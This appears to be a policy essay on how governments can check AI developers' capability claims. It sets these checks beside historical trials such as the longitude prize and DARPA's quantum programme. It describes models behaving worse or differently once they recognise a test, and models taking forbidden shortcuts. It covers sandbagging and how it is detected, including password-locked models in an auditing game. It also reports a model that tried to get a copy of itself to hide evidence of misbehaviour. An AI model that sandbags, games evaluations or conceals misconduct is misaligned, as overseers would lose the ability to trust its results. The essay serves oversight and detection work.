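A model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave better in it. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study from OpenAI, compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. A false description of what the test measured moved the results in the opposite direction from a true one.

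This may explain a result that at first seems to contradict Hsu and Arnesen's. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the instructions began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The added line revealed both that the task was a test and what it measured, so Hsu and Arnesen would probably have expected an effect. The result comes from a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

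Both experiments measured conduct, but an evaluator can use the same method to look for hidden ability. The evaluator could present the same hacking tasks as a safety test in half of the runs and as a customer's routine security check in the other half. If the model solves many more of them in the customer runs, its score on the safety test understates what it can do.

Anthropic argued in 2025 that its model Claude Opus 4 would gain little by hiding its abilities, because people give models that seem weak less work and fewer chances to cause harm. METR countered that a model with harmful aims could mislead researchers about the pace of progress while it waited for a better opportunity. Anthropic also thought that its intensive training for reliable performance would have made it very difficult for the model to underperform on purpose. METR replied that if this training had used mostly short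 tasks, the model could still have held back on long ones. Neither side had direct evidence of what a model with harmful aims would do, so an agency shouldn't rely on the argument that a model has little to gain by hiding an ability.

### How well detection works

The most thorough test of detection methods was a contest that AISI ran with Anthropic and FAR.AI, a research nonprofit. A "red team" prepared five models for a "blue team" to examine (Taylor, Black and colleagues, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, 2025). Two performed below their ability unless their instructions contained a hidden password, which allowed the red team to prove that the ability was there. The other three performed at their full ability, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as switching languages or using too many double negatives, to cause false alarms.

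The blue team of three or four people spent 160 person-hours examining the models without training them further, then had another 80 person-hours in which it could train them. The table gives the team's confidence that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it was | Before training | With training allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking tasks only | 93% | 49% |
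| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the blue team was right only about Oak. It suspected all three honest models and recommended Cedar as the only one fit for release. Cedar's transcripts contained nothing suspicious, because its mistakes looked like those of a weaker model. Changing the instructions didn't help much, since it raised some honest models' scores more than Cedar's. The blue team also used probes, programs that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. These correctly pointed to Cedar, but they also reacted to double negatives, so the team did not trust them.

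Yew was a small model that the red team had padded to look larger. The blue team therefore expected more of it and suspected that its real failures were deliberate. Officials who have just read a developer's claims of transformative capability could easily make the same mistake.

Further training worked better. When the blue team trained models on a single correct example of the task, Cedar's scores rose so much that the team identified it as holding back. The team ran out of time to do the same for Oak's hacking tasks or for Yew, so it was still right about only two of the five models. Later analysis showed that one example would have restored Oak's performance too.

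But training also raised some honest models' scores. Baobab gained 10 percentage points on a science test, which was the minimum a model had to be hiding to count as a sandbagger in the contest. The size of a gain also doesn't show how much a model was hiding. Training on one example raised Oak's hacking score by about 35 points, although the password raised it by only 13. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model that hides an ability for its own reasons might be harder to retrain than one with a password.

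Statistical tests can catch some simpler cases. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) used the answers of about 170 models to work out how hard each question in a safety benchmark was. Their method flags unlikely patterns of answers, such as failing easy questions but passing hard ones. To test it, they told models both that they were being tested and that they should be extremely cautious. The method flagged 90 to 97 per cent of the runs in which models followed this instruction on only some of the questions, but only 35 per cent of those in which they followed it on all of them.

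A comparison with each model's earlier results caught 84 per cent of the runs that the first method handled badly. Together the two tests caught 94 to 97 per cent of runs of all kinds. But if a developer has understated its model's abilities from the beginning, there will be no accurate earlier results to compare. The models that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues studied hid their usual willingness to answer harmful requests, not an ability, and none had been trained to evade detection.

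The first test was set so that it would wrongly flag 10 per cent of ordinary models. If 5 of 100 models were sandbagging and the test caught all of them, it would also raise 9 or 10 false alarms, so about two thirds of its alarms would be wrong.

Simpler methods, such as asking a model whether it sandbagged, have done worse. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked ordinary models 11 yes-or-no questions about whether they had sandbagged. One falsely confessed on 3 questions and a smaller one on 6, while three others made no false confessions. A confession is therefore weak evidence unless the evaluator knows how often that model confesses falsely.

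Evaluators can also look for scores worse than guessing would produce, a method psychologists have long used to detect faked memory loss. Someone who guesses on 100 four-option questions will get about 25 right, and has about a 1 per cent chance of getting 15 or fewer. A score that low suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this method on small models that had been told to do badly, but their scores did not fall below chance. One model mostly chose the option in the same position, whatever the answer there said, which produces about as many correct answers as guessing. Evaluators can detect this habit by shuffling the options, but *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* acknowledges that a more sophisticated model could avoid it.

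Detection is also getting harder. AISI found in 2025 that its monitors became less accurate on a complex task, partly because they confused honest mistakes with deliberate ones. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of the properties that let people monitor models were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. An agency should therefore investigate any alarm, but treat the absence of one as weak evidence that the model has shown everything it can do.

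### Checks on the model

For many decisions, an agency doesn't need to know why a score was low. An agency that wants to know whether a model can help an attacker, for example, can try to bring the ability out and base its decision on the best result.

The most useful check is to train the model on a few correct examples of the task. The examples have to match the task closely, because training on other tasks did not reliably reveal abilities that a model hid only in one area. They also must not contain an answer the model can simply copy. In AISI's contest, honest models learned from one example to win or draw nearly every game of noughts and crosses, because their opponent always made the same moves and they could copy the winning sequence.

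The evaluator should give the same training to another model that it has good reason to believe is not holding back. If that model gains 8 points and the developer's model gains 40, the developer should explain the difference. If both gain 40, the training examples probably taught them the task.

The evaluator can also compare test results with the developer's own use of the model. Suppose the logs show that a model completed 60 of 100 randomly chosen programming tasks for the developer's staff. The evaluator could run the same tasks again with the original files and instructions. If the model now completes only 30, the difference is too large to be chance. It may still have an innocent cause, such as an internal tool that the evaluator didn't have, but the developer should then supply that tool.

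Testing several versions can reveal a suspicious pattern of progress. For example, a new model might beat its predecessor at mathematics, programming and biology but do much worse at hacking. The developer may have removed hacking material from the training data, in which case its records should show when and how. The evaluator should also test the version that the developer's staff use, if it differs from the one in the application.

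None of this helps if the developer supplies a different model from the one it uses. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues showed that evaluators can often detect a substitution by comparing answers to the same 500 questions. Their method correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. However, it shows only whether a model still behaves the same way, not whether it is the identical file.

### Signed answers and private interviews

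Some of the evidence exists only in the developer's records and its staff's memories. For its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, METR gave the company an "assurance checklist" of the assumptions its conclusions depended on and asked the company to confirm them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading. An automated review of GPT-5's reasoning also increased METR's confidence, because it suggested that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose.

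METR used a similar checklist with Anthropic that year and published the questions, though not the answers. It asked Anthropic to confirm ten assumptions, including these:

- Anthropic had not trained or changed the model in a way that would silently reduce an ability covered by the company's own safety thresholds.
- Nobody had seen the model, or any earlier version from its training, sandbag or reason about how to do badly in tests, and Anthropic had run monitoring that should have caught this.
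- The written reasoning that METR saw was complete, and Anthropic had not trained it to look harmless.
- METR had enough access to get roughly the best performance that anyone had seen inside the company.
- Anthropic was not aware of any abilities that depended on tools, settings or instructions it had not shared.
- Anthropic had told METR everything its researchers would consider essential for estimating the upper limit of the model's dangerous abilities.

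A developer can exaggerate or understate in a vague report without writing anything false, but this is much harder when it has to confirm or deny precise statements like these. An agency should have the responsible executive and the researcher who led the tests sign the answers, and require the developer to correct them if it learns more. In the United States, knowingly giving a federal agency false information about a material fact is a crime, so a developer risks more by signing a false answer to an agency than to a nonprofit.

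Even an honest company can give a wrong answer. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its risk report. The agency should therefore ask to see the records behind a few of the most important answers.

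METR also wanted to check the answers with employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By the time METR published its review, it had interviewed only one person, who did not substantially contradict the company. If one employee in ten knew that an answer was wrong, an evaluator would have a 10 per cent chance of reaching such a person by interviewing one employee at random, and a 65 per cent chance by interviewing ten. The evaluator can improve those odds by asking to speak to the engineers who ran the tests.

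### What has changed since 2025

When METR published the Anthropic review in October 2025, it acknowledged that it had often needed to assume good faith, and that its methods would not work against a developer that tried to game the review. Evaluators have since gained much better access. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a version without safeguards, the model's raw reasoning, updated answers to METR's questions and information about incidents inside the company. In some of those incidents, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

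METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported such behaviour, but said it might worry more about a later model that misbehaved less, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. It wrote that evaluators cannot rule this out with ordinary pre-release tests and need deep access to the developer's internal systems. METR also warned the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI could have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information.

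METR's embedded evaluators at Anthropic have much wider access. METR found that the company had understated its research acceleration, which shows that such evaluators can correct a developer that lets them look. It is weaker evidence that they would catch a developer determined to deceive them. An agency could test this with a contest like AISI's, in which a developer hides an ability in some of its models and falsifies some of the matching records, and embedded evaluators have a month to find out which ones.

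## Running a government trial in stages

Thorough tests take time and money, but a government doesn't have to pay for them all at once. It can start with a cheap check, pay for a harder one only if the claim passes, and hold back the largest sum until someone has shown that the technology works. Britain did this in the eighteenth century with a watch for finding longitude, and the United States is doing it now with quantum computers. American officials were less careful with claims that a laser could destroy missiles and that software could find terrorists' hidden messages.

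### The longitude prize

Sailors in the early 1700s could work out latitude from the height of the sun but had no reliable way to find longitude. The Earth turns 15 degrees an hour, so a navigator who knows the local time and the time at home can calculate longitude from the difference, but no clock of the period kept time well enough on a moving ship.

In the Longitude Act of 1714, Parliament offered £10,000 for a method of finding a ship's longitude to within one degree, £15,000 for two thirds of a degree and £20,000 for half a degree, or 30 nautical miles. The method had to achieve this accuracy on a voyage from Britain to the West Indies. A clock could win the full prize only if it was wrong by no more than about two minutes on arrival, or roughly 3 seconds a day over six weeks. Parliament also let the commissioners who judged the prize spend up to £2,000 on promising experiments.

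John Harrison, a carpenter and self-taught clockmaker, took a large sea clock to Lisbon in 1736, and it performed well. From 1737 the commissioners paid him to build better ones, usually £500 at a time. His fourth timekeeper, now called H4, was a watch about 13 centimetres across. Harrison's son William sailed for Jamaica with it in November 1761, and after 81 days it seemed to be only 5 seconds slow.

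That figure depended on a correction. A watch that loses the same amount every day is still useful, because the navigator can add the loss back. The Harrisons allowed for a loss of about 2⅔ seconds a day, which came to 216 seconds over the voyage, or 54 minutes of longitude. Without the correction, H4 would have missed the half-degree (30-minute) limit. The commissioners objected that the Harrisons had not declared the correction in advance, and that astronomers did not know Jamaica's longitude accurately enough. They granted Harrison £2,500, but withheld £1,000 of it until he completed a second trial.

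William Harrison declared the expected rate of the watch, H4, before he left for Barbados in March 1764. Two astronomers, Nevil Maskelyne and Charles Green, had gone ahead to establish the island's longitude. After 47 days H4 was wrong by 39 seconds, about a third of the error allowed for the full prize.

The commissioners accepted the result but did not pay the £20,000. Under a new act of 1765, Harrison would get half of it, less the £2,500, for explaining how the watch worked and handing it over. He would get the other half only after proof that other people could make watches like it. That August, six experts watched him take H4 apart. One of them, the watchmaker Larcum Kendall, then spent more than two years making a copy, for which the commissioners paid about £500. James Cook carried the copy on his second voyage, from 1772 to 1775, and came to rely on it.

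Harrison thought that Parliament had changed the rules after he had won. He had a point, but the demand for copies was sensible, since a navy with hundreds of ships had little use for a watch that only one elderly man could make. The demand also produced the trial's best evidence, a copy by another maker that worked for three years in both tropical and Antarctic waters. Parliament was wrong to leave the requirement out of the original terms, which asked only for a method that was "practicable and useful at sea".

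Harrison also accused his judges of having an interest in the outcome. Maskelyne became Astronomer Royal in 1765, which made him a commissioner. He was the leading promoter of a rival method, which used the moon's position among the stars as a clock. He tested H4 at Greenwich for ten months and concluded that it could not be trusted to within one degree on a six-week voyage. Harrison blamed changes to the watch since the sea trial, as well as Maskelyne's bias. The bias is hard to prove, since Maskelyne was not competing for the prize himself and H4's success at Barbados rested partly on his measurements. Even so, the commissioners should have chosen someone else to run the Greenwich test, because nobody could be sure he was impartial.

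The commissioners wanted two more watches from Harrison, who was by then in his seventies. He made one, which King George III tested in 1772, and Parliament granted Harrison £8,750 the following year. He received about £23,000 in all, but the commissioners never declared him the winner.

### The X-ray laser

In the 1980s Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped invent the hydrogen bomb, promoted a laser weapon that would use a nuclear explosion in space to fire beams of X-rays at missiles. Scientists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory tested the idea in underground nuclear explosions. The laser became part of the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against Soviet missiles.

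Teller wrote to Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, on 22 December 1983. He said that measurements from a nuclear test agreed closely with predictions and that the laser was ready for engineering, according to *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988), a report by Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO). A year later he wrote to the national security adviser and to Paul Nitze, the chief arms negotiator, about a much brighter version called Super-Excalibur. He told Nitze that one laser the size of an executive desk could potentially shoot down every Soviet land-based missile, if they all flew into its view. Super-Excalibur was then mainly a theory and had not undergone a nuclear test.

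Roy Woodruff, who was in charge of Livermore's weapons work, drafted letters of correction to Keyworth and Nitze. He wanted to tell Keyworth that critical experiments had to come before engineering, and to tell Nitze that a weapon close to Teller's description was "Not impossible, but very unlikely". The laboratory's director, Roger Batzel, preferred that he send neither. Batzel thought Keyworth, a physicist, already knew Teller to be a "technical optimist". Woodruff gave both men his views in person, but he left nothing in writing with Nitze and never reached the national security adviser. He resigned his post in October 1985. He later said the laboratory had reduced him to entry-level status, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Probes Report That Teller Gave Misleading ‘Star Wars’ Data*.

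Meanwhile, Livermore's scientists had discovered a problem with their measurements. GAO's *SDI Program* (1986) explains that the laser pulse interacted strongly with the device that measured it, so nobody could be sure the quoted power was correct. In April 1985 Teller's colleague Lowell Wood had briefed William Casey, the director of the CIA, using test results that Livermore later found to be wrong. Livermore presented results to the missile-defence office in June and had to hold another briefing in July to revise them. Woodruff tried to put his own view to Casey but could not get a meeting.

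Officials tried to speed the project up despite the uncertainty. The Defense Department gave Livermore $20 million for it in the 1986 budget year, and proposed transferring another $62 million to the weapons laboratories, mostly for X-ray laser research at Livermore. GAO saw no reason to have delayed the latest test, and reported that even the scientists who had found problems generally supported the programme. Their support shows that the research was worth doing, but it does not show that Teller's weapon was likely.

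When Woodruff's complaint became public, a congressman asked GAO to investigate. In 1988 GAO concluded that Livermore's official representatives, including Woodruff, had made statements similar to most of those he criticised. For example, in a January 1984 memorandum he had described two of the three measurements as in "excellent quantitative agreement with predictions". Scientists who knew the project disagreed about whether Teller and Wood had been accurate.

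This finding is much weaker than it may appear. GAO used Livermore's official statements as its standard and did not check whether they or the advocates' statements were correct, so it could establish only that the two were similar. If the laboratory had exaggerated too, the comparison would not have revealed it. The Energy Department's investigators were hardly outsiders, since one had directed Livermore and the other had headed a sister laboratory. Officials who had received the claims said they did not feel misled, but few officials would want to admit that they had been. In 1989 GAO refused a congressman's request to retract its report, although it acknowledged that some of the scientists might have changed their minds since, according to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs*.

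In his unsent letter to Nitze, Woodruff estimated that the laser could reach its first brightness goal with about $150 million a year for several years, and that a complete weapon would then cost several billion dollars more. The government could have taken a better approach by paying for the first step and refusing to discuss the second until two different kinds of instrument, at least one from another laboratory, had confirmed the brightness. It cut the project's budget sharply in 1988 and cancelled the last planned test in 1992, without ever getting a weapon.

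### Dennis Montgomery's software

In 2003 Dennis Montgomery, co-founder of eTreppid Technologies, a small Nevada software company, persuaded the CIA that he could find al-Qaeda messages hidden in Al Jazeera's television broadcasts. His software produced strings of letters and numbers, which officials interpreted as flight numbers and coordinates. On 21 December the government raised the national threat level to orange, partly because of this intelligence. Over Christmas, Air France cancelled six flights between Paris and Los Angeles.

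No attack came, but that did not show whether the software worked, because believers could conclude that the warnings had prevented one. A blind test would have been far more informative. Officials could have tossed a coin for each of 20 recordings to decide whether to hide a code in it, then asked Montgomery which ones contained codes. His chance of getting all 20 right by guessing would have been about one in a million. If he had objected that the software recognised only al-Qaeda's way of hiding messages, officials could have given him the same broadcasts twice, unlabelled and in a different order, and checked whether he found the same codes both times.

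Secrecy made such checks less likely. Montgomery would not explain his method, and the CIA told few people where its intelligence came from, so most of the experts who might have doubted the source never heard of it. The French government had not asked for the warnings, but they had led to cancelled flights, and it wanted to know what they were based on. In the 2010 Playboy article that exposed the affair, Aram Roston reported that a French technology company had tried to find or recreate the codes. The company concluded that the broadcasts did not contain them, partly because the pictures had too few pixels to hold them.

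The CIA then stopped relying on the software, but it did not effectively warn the rest of the government. The New York Times reported in 2011 that Montgomery and his associates had received more than $20 million in government contracts. The Air Force agreed to pay $3 million as late as 2009, though one of its officials knew that other agencies were sceptical.

More evidence emerged after Montgomery fell out with his business partner in 2006 and the two went to court. Former colleagues told the FBI that he had faked demonstrations of another program, which was supposed to recognise weapons in video. But the government persuaded the judge to keep details of the intelligence work out of the case on national security grounds, which also kept the CIA's mistake from the public. Montgomery has maintained that his technology was real. He sued the journalist James Risen for calling it a hoax and lost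 in 2016, after failing to produce the software that could have proved his case. An appeals court upheld the ruling in 2017.

### DARPA's trial of quantum computers

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which follow the laws of quantum physics and could make some calculations practical that ordinary computers cannot do. Companies have promised for years that such machines will transform chemistry and medicine, but they have not yet built one that pays for itself. DARPA, the American defence research agency, began its Quantum Benchmarking Initiative in July 2024 to find out whether anyone can build a useful quantum computer by 2033, meaning one whose computing is worth more than it costs. *The Quantum Benchmarking Initiative (QBI)* (Stoutimore, 2025), written while Stoutimore was the programme's deputy manager, describes the three stages that companies have to pass.

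| Stage | What the company has to show | Length | Maximum payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A plausible design for a useful machine | 6 months | $1 million |
| B | A research plan, with its main risks and the prototypes that would reduce them | 12 months | $15 million |
| C | That the machine can be built as designed and works as intended | Varies by company | $300 million |

Payments rise with the strength of the evidence. A company that fails at Stage A has cost DARPA at most one three-hundredth of the maximum payment at Stage C. The first two stages mostly cover designs and plans, and at Stage C a government team also tests the hardware (IBM, 2026).

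DARPA's main advantage is its staff. By July 2025 it had eleven partner organisations and more than 293 experts, whose time added up to 137.5 full-time jobs. In Stage A, engineers graded each design on about 50 criteria, from "does not meet" to "greatly exceeds". Physicists analysed selected parts in depth, and a separate group estimated how useful the machine would be. If each full-time job cost $300,000 a year, the team would cost about $41 million a year, which is modest for a programme that could pay six companies up to $1.8 billion.

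DARPA also tries to avoid Maskelyne's problem. Its *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative Topic (QBIT)* (2025) says that an organisation that helps to check the companies may be excluded from competing as one of them, and that everyone who checks must sign conflict-of-interest agreements. It also says that value will generally be measured in dollars, but that each company should propose how to calculate it. Letting companies propose the method is the weakest part of the criterion, because a company whose machine costs $1 billion has a strong reason to value the machine's work at $1.5 billion. The separate estimate therefore matters a great deal.

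Nearly 20 companies entered Stage A in April 2025, according to DARPA (2025). DARPA's *Stage B Selection* (2025) lists eleven companies in Stage B by 6 November. Four of those, Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM and IonQ, moved up to Stage C in October 2026. They joined Microsoft and PsiQuantum, which had come from an earlier pilot programme. The other seven remained in Stage B, and Google and the French company Quandela were in Stage A. A company that disappears from DARPA's public list may have failed or only be waiting for its next contract, so outsiders cannot easily tell how strict the trial has been.

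IonQ's agreement runs through 2029, but Edwards (2026), in *DARPA Adds 4 Companies to QBI's Final Stage*, reports that any money beyond the first instalment depends on future budgets and DARPA's decisions. IonQ's chief executive still called the promotion to the final stage "a significant vote of confidence", and IBM's head of research said it validated the strength of the company's approach. DARPA says it isn't picking winners, but companies will advertise each stage they pass, and investors may think a company has passed the hardest test when it has only been allowed to take it.

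The programme's managers have become more optimistic. In July 2025 Stoutimore wrote that the technology's transformative impact was a credible hypothesis but "not proven". In March 2026, after becoming managing director, he said a useful machine by 2033 "now seems likely" (DARPA, *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative expands quest to separate hype from reality*, 2026). In October he said his team "increasingly" expected one (Stanciuc, *DARPA picks 4 more teams to prove a useful quantum computer*, 2026).

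DARPA argues that, because the companies use different technologies and face different obstacles, at least one is more likely than not to succeed. If each of the six companies in Stage C had a 15 per cent chance, and their chances were independent, the probability that at least one succeeded would be 62 per cent. But the companies share one obstacle, which is that the results of a working machine may not be worth the cost. If there were a one in three chance that this would make all of them fail, the probability would drop to about 42 per cent.

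Stoutimore's change of mind is meaningful evidence because his team has seen the companies' confidential plans. But it is still a forecast, since none of the six has completed Stage C. People who run a programme also tend to come to believe in its subject. DARPA limits its managers' terms to bring in new perspectives, but here the founding manager's deputy succeeded him.

### What to copy from the four cases

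An AI agency should settle its criterion before the trial and include everything that could decide the outcome. The Longitude Act specified the required accuracy to a fraction of a degree, but it did not cover corrections for the watch's rate or the need for copies. The commissioners and Harrison argued about both. An AI developer might want to exclude some failed runs or adjust a score for a faulty tool. The agency can allow such corrections if the developer declares them before the first run.

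Dissenters inside the developer should be able to write to everyone who received the claim. Woodruff had access to Keyworth and Nitze, but officials can easily forget a conversation, while Teller's letters stayed in the files. The agency could ask the developer to name the people responsible for the relevant research, and let each send a page of objections directly to the agency. Some objections will come from rivalry or caution, and Woodruff's earlier statements show that a dissenter is not always consistent, so the agency should treat an objection as a suggestion for what to test next. Governments must also avoid discouraging dissent. After GAO's report on the X-ray laser, the energy secretary warned weapons scientists not to disagree publicly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public*.

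Other people should then try to get the same result with their own equipment. Kendall's copy confirmed Harrison's claim, and the French company's failure to find any codes undermined Montgomery's. It helps to choose checkers who would suffer from a mistake, as the French did when their flights were cancelled. For a claim about hacking, an agency could involve the people who defend government networks. These defenders will waste money on unnecessary protection if the developer has exaggerated the ability, and attackers may get past them if it has understated it.

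Paying in stages limits the cost of mistakes, even when the early checks are poor. Suppose ten developers each ask for $200 million and only two have the capability. A government that believed them all would spend $1.6 billion on false claims. Now suppose it uses DARPA's payments for the first two stages, and the first stage eliminates four of the eight false claims and the second eliminates three of the remaining four. The government would spend $8 million on false claims in the first stage, $60 million in the second, and $200 million if it paid the full amount to the one that passed both stages, for a total of $268 million. The main drawback is that the two honest developers would wait longer for their money.

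Payments like DARPA's may not influence a large AI developer much, however. A quantum start-up may need $1 million to complete its design, but a company valued at hundreds of billions of dollars does not. It will care more about the special treatment at the end and about being able to announce that it has passed a stage. The agency should therefore write the public description of each result itself, so the developer can't present passing an early stage as proof of the whole claim.

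### A trial that keeps up with AI

Harrison was still waiting for his last payment fourteen years after he finished H4, and a quantum company needs about a year and a half to complete Stages A and B. An AI trial at either pace would be useless, because newer models would overtake the one being tested before the trial ended. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and released its successor, Mythos 5, two months later. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR tested in June, never broke into the British government's hardest simulated network, but two newer OpenAI models had done so by November.

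Many AI tests are much quicker than a sea voyage. An evaluator can run dozens of copies of a model at once, and each copy of GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours to get through that network. Reproduction is also easier than it was for Harrison, who had to reveal his methods because other people needed to make the watches. An AI developer can serve millions of users with one model. A government therefore usually needs to know that other testers get the same results, not that another company could build the same model, so the developer can keep most of its training secrets.

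A trial for a claim about automated research, for example, could take about five months:

- In the first two weeks, the developer files its claim, its test records and any objections from its staff. An evaluator runs the model on a few prepared tasks, and the trial stops if it fails most of them.
- Over the next six weeks, the evaluator runs the full test on tasks the developer has not seen, and a second team repeats part of it. Human researchers should have attempted the same tasks before the developer applied, because their work takes the longest.
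- For the last three months, researchers outside the developer use the model in their ordinary work. The evaluator randomly decides which projects may use it, then compares how much useful work the researchers complete with and without it.

Even in five months, the developer will probably release a new model. It should be allowed to enter that model at the next stage, but only after the evaluator reruns a sample of the earlier tests on it. The evaluator should also keep access to the original model, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a better result came from the new model or from easier tasks. Without these checks, a company could pass each stage with a different specialised model and never show that any one of them could do everything the company claimed.

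A long trial also creates a problem that DARPA is less likely to face. By the time a developer has proved its claim, several cheaper models may have the same ability. The claim would still be true, but the government might no longer need to pay for the developer's model or grant an exemption to get it. The final stage should therefore include a comparison with the best model available to buy or download at that time.

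Some claims take longer than five months to test. To check a developer's claim that its model will halve the time needed to develop a medicine, doctors have to give the medicine to patients and may have to follow them for years. The trial can show fairly quickly whether the model proposes better drug candidates than chemists do, but not whether it halves development time. A government can still strengthen its networks as soon as the first stage suggests that a model is dangerous, without deciding whether the developer deserves anything in return.

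To meet this timetable, a government needs to have its evaluators, contracts and tasks ready in advance. DARPA keeps its team of experts together between applications, accepts new proposals for Stage A as they arrive, and lets companies complete their milestones early. An AI agency would need to do the same and replace its tasks whenever ordinary models begin to solve them.

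## Checking evidence the developer will not publish

A trial on fresh tasks can show what a model does, but not how quickly a company's research has moved. The evidence for that is in the company's internal records, which it may refuse to publish. The best-documented case is Anthropic's account of how much AI has accelerated its own research. In 2026 that account led to two Anthropic risk reports, several reviews by METR and a dispute with a committee of the British Parliament.

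### Two risk reports from Anthropic

In its February 2026 risk report, which covered models up to Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, which METR thought provided little evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR objected more broadly that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it.

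METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's evidence. Much of that evidence was also not public. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the survey, internal tests of research ability, and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had seen some of this material through other work, but it did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

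Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the private version, Anthropic's best estimate was slightly under two, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

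The public wording matched Anthropic's best guess but left out how close the call was. For instance, if an estimate of 1.97 had a standard error of 0.3, the true figure would have a 46 per cent chance of being above 2. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

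Disclosing that the factor might exceed 2 would not have helped a competitor build a better model. A developer can make an uncertain finding look settled without withholding any numbers, so officials should compare how confident it sounds in public and in private, as well as look for missing facts.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR carried out a much deeper assessment from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute (the computing power used to train models), headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which it used mostly to analyse data. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic,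 so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR neither requested nor received access to test the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them.

The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Epoch AI designed. The index combines many benchmarks, because a single one is a poor guide to years of progress. Early models fail nearly all of a given benchmark's tasks, and later models solve nearly all of them. The index estimates how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is, which puts models that took different tests on the same scale. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. If they had risen by 10 points a year before and 19 points a year after, the acceleration would be 1.9.

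| What METR estimated | Result |
|---|---|
| Growth in Anthropic's index scores since October 2025, relative to March 2024 to October 2025 | 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same growth under other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Growth when the analysis includes models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Overall pace of improvement at Anthropic on well-specified tasks | About twice the earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising |
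| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | Perhaps 80 per cent |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or assumptions about how hard the tasks are. METR found that most of the alternative methods fitted the data about equally well, so officials should use the range of 1.1 to 2.9. That range runs from research that has hardly accelerated to research that goes nearly three times as fast.

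METR suggested that the figure of 1.4 might be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Anthropic also had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later growth look more impressive than it was.

Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, someone could argue that Anthropic made one big jump with Mythos and then continued at its old pace. The scores of the unreleased models make that much less plausible, because they continue the steeper trend. But they do not rule out a jump followed by faster growth. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), an anonymous commenter redrew METR's chart and found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fitted it quite well.

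Data from outside Anthropic provide only indirect support. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that three of four measures of progress since 2023 had sped up, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Developers began releasing these models in 2024, during the period METR used as its baseline. The finding therefore makes acceleration in AI more believable in general, but does not show that Anthropic sped up again after October 2025.

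### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025, but that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026. By that estimate, if Anthropic now makes two years' progress in one, AI is responsible for 0.8 of the extra year, and without AI the company would still be progressing 1.2 times as fast as before.

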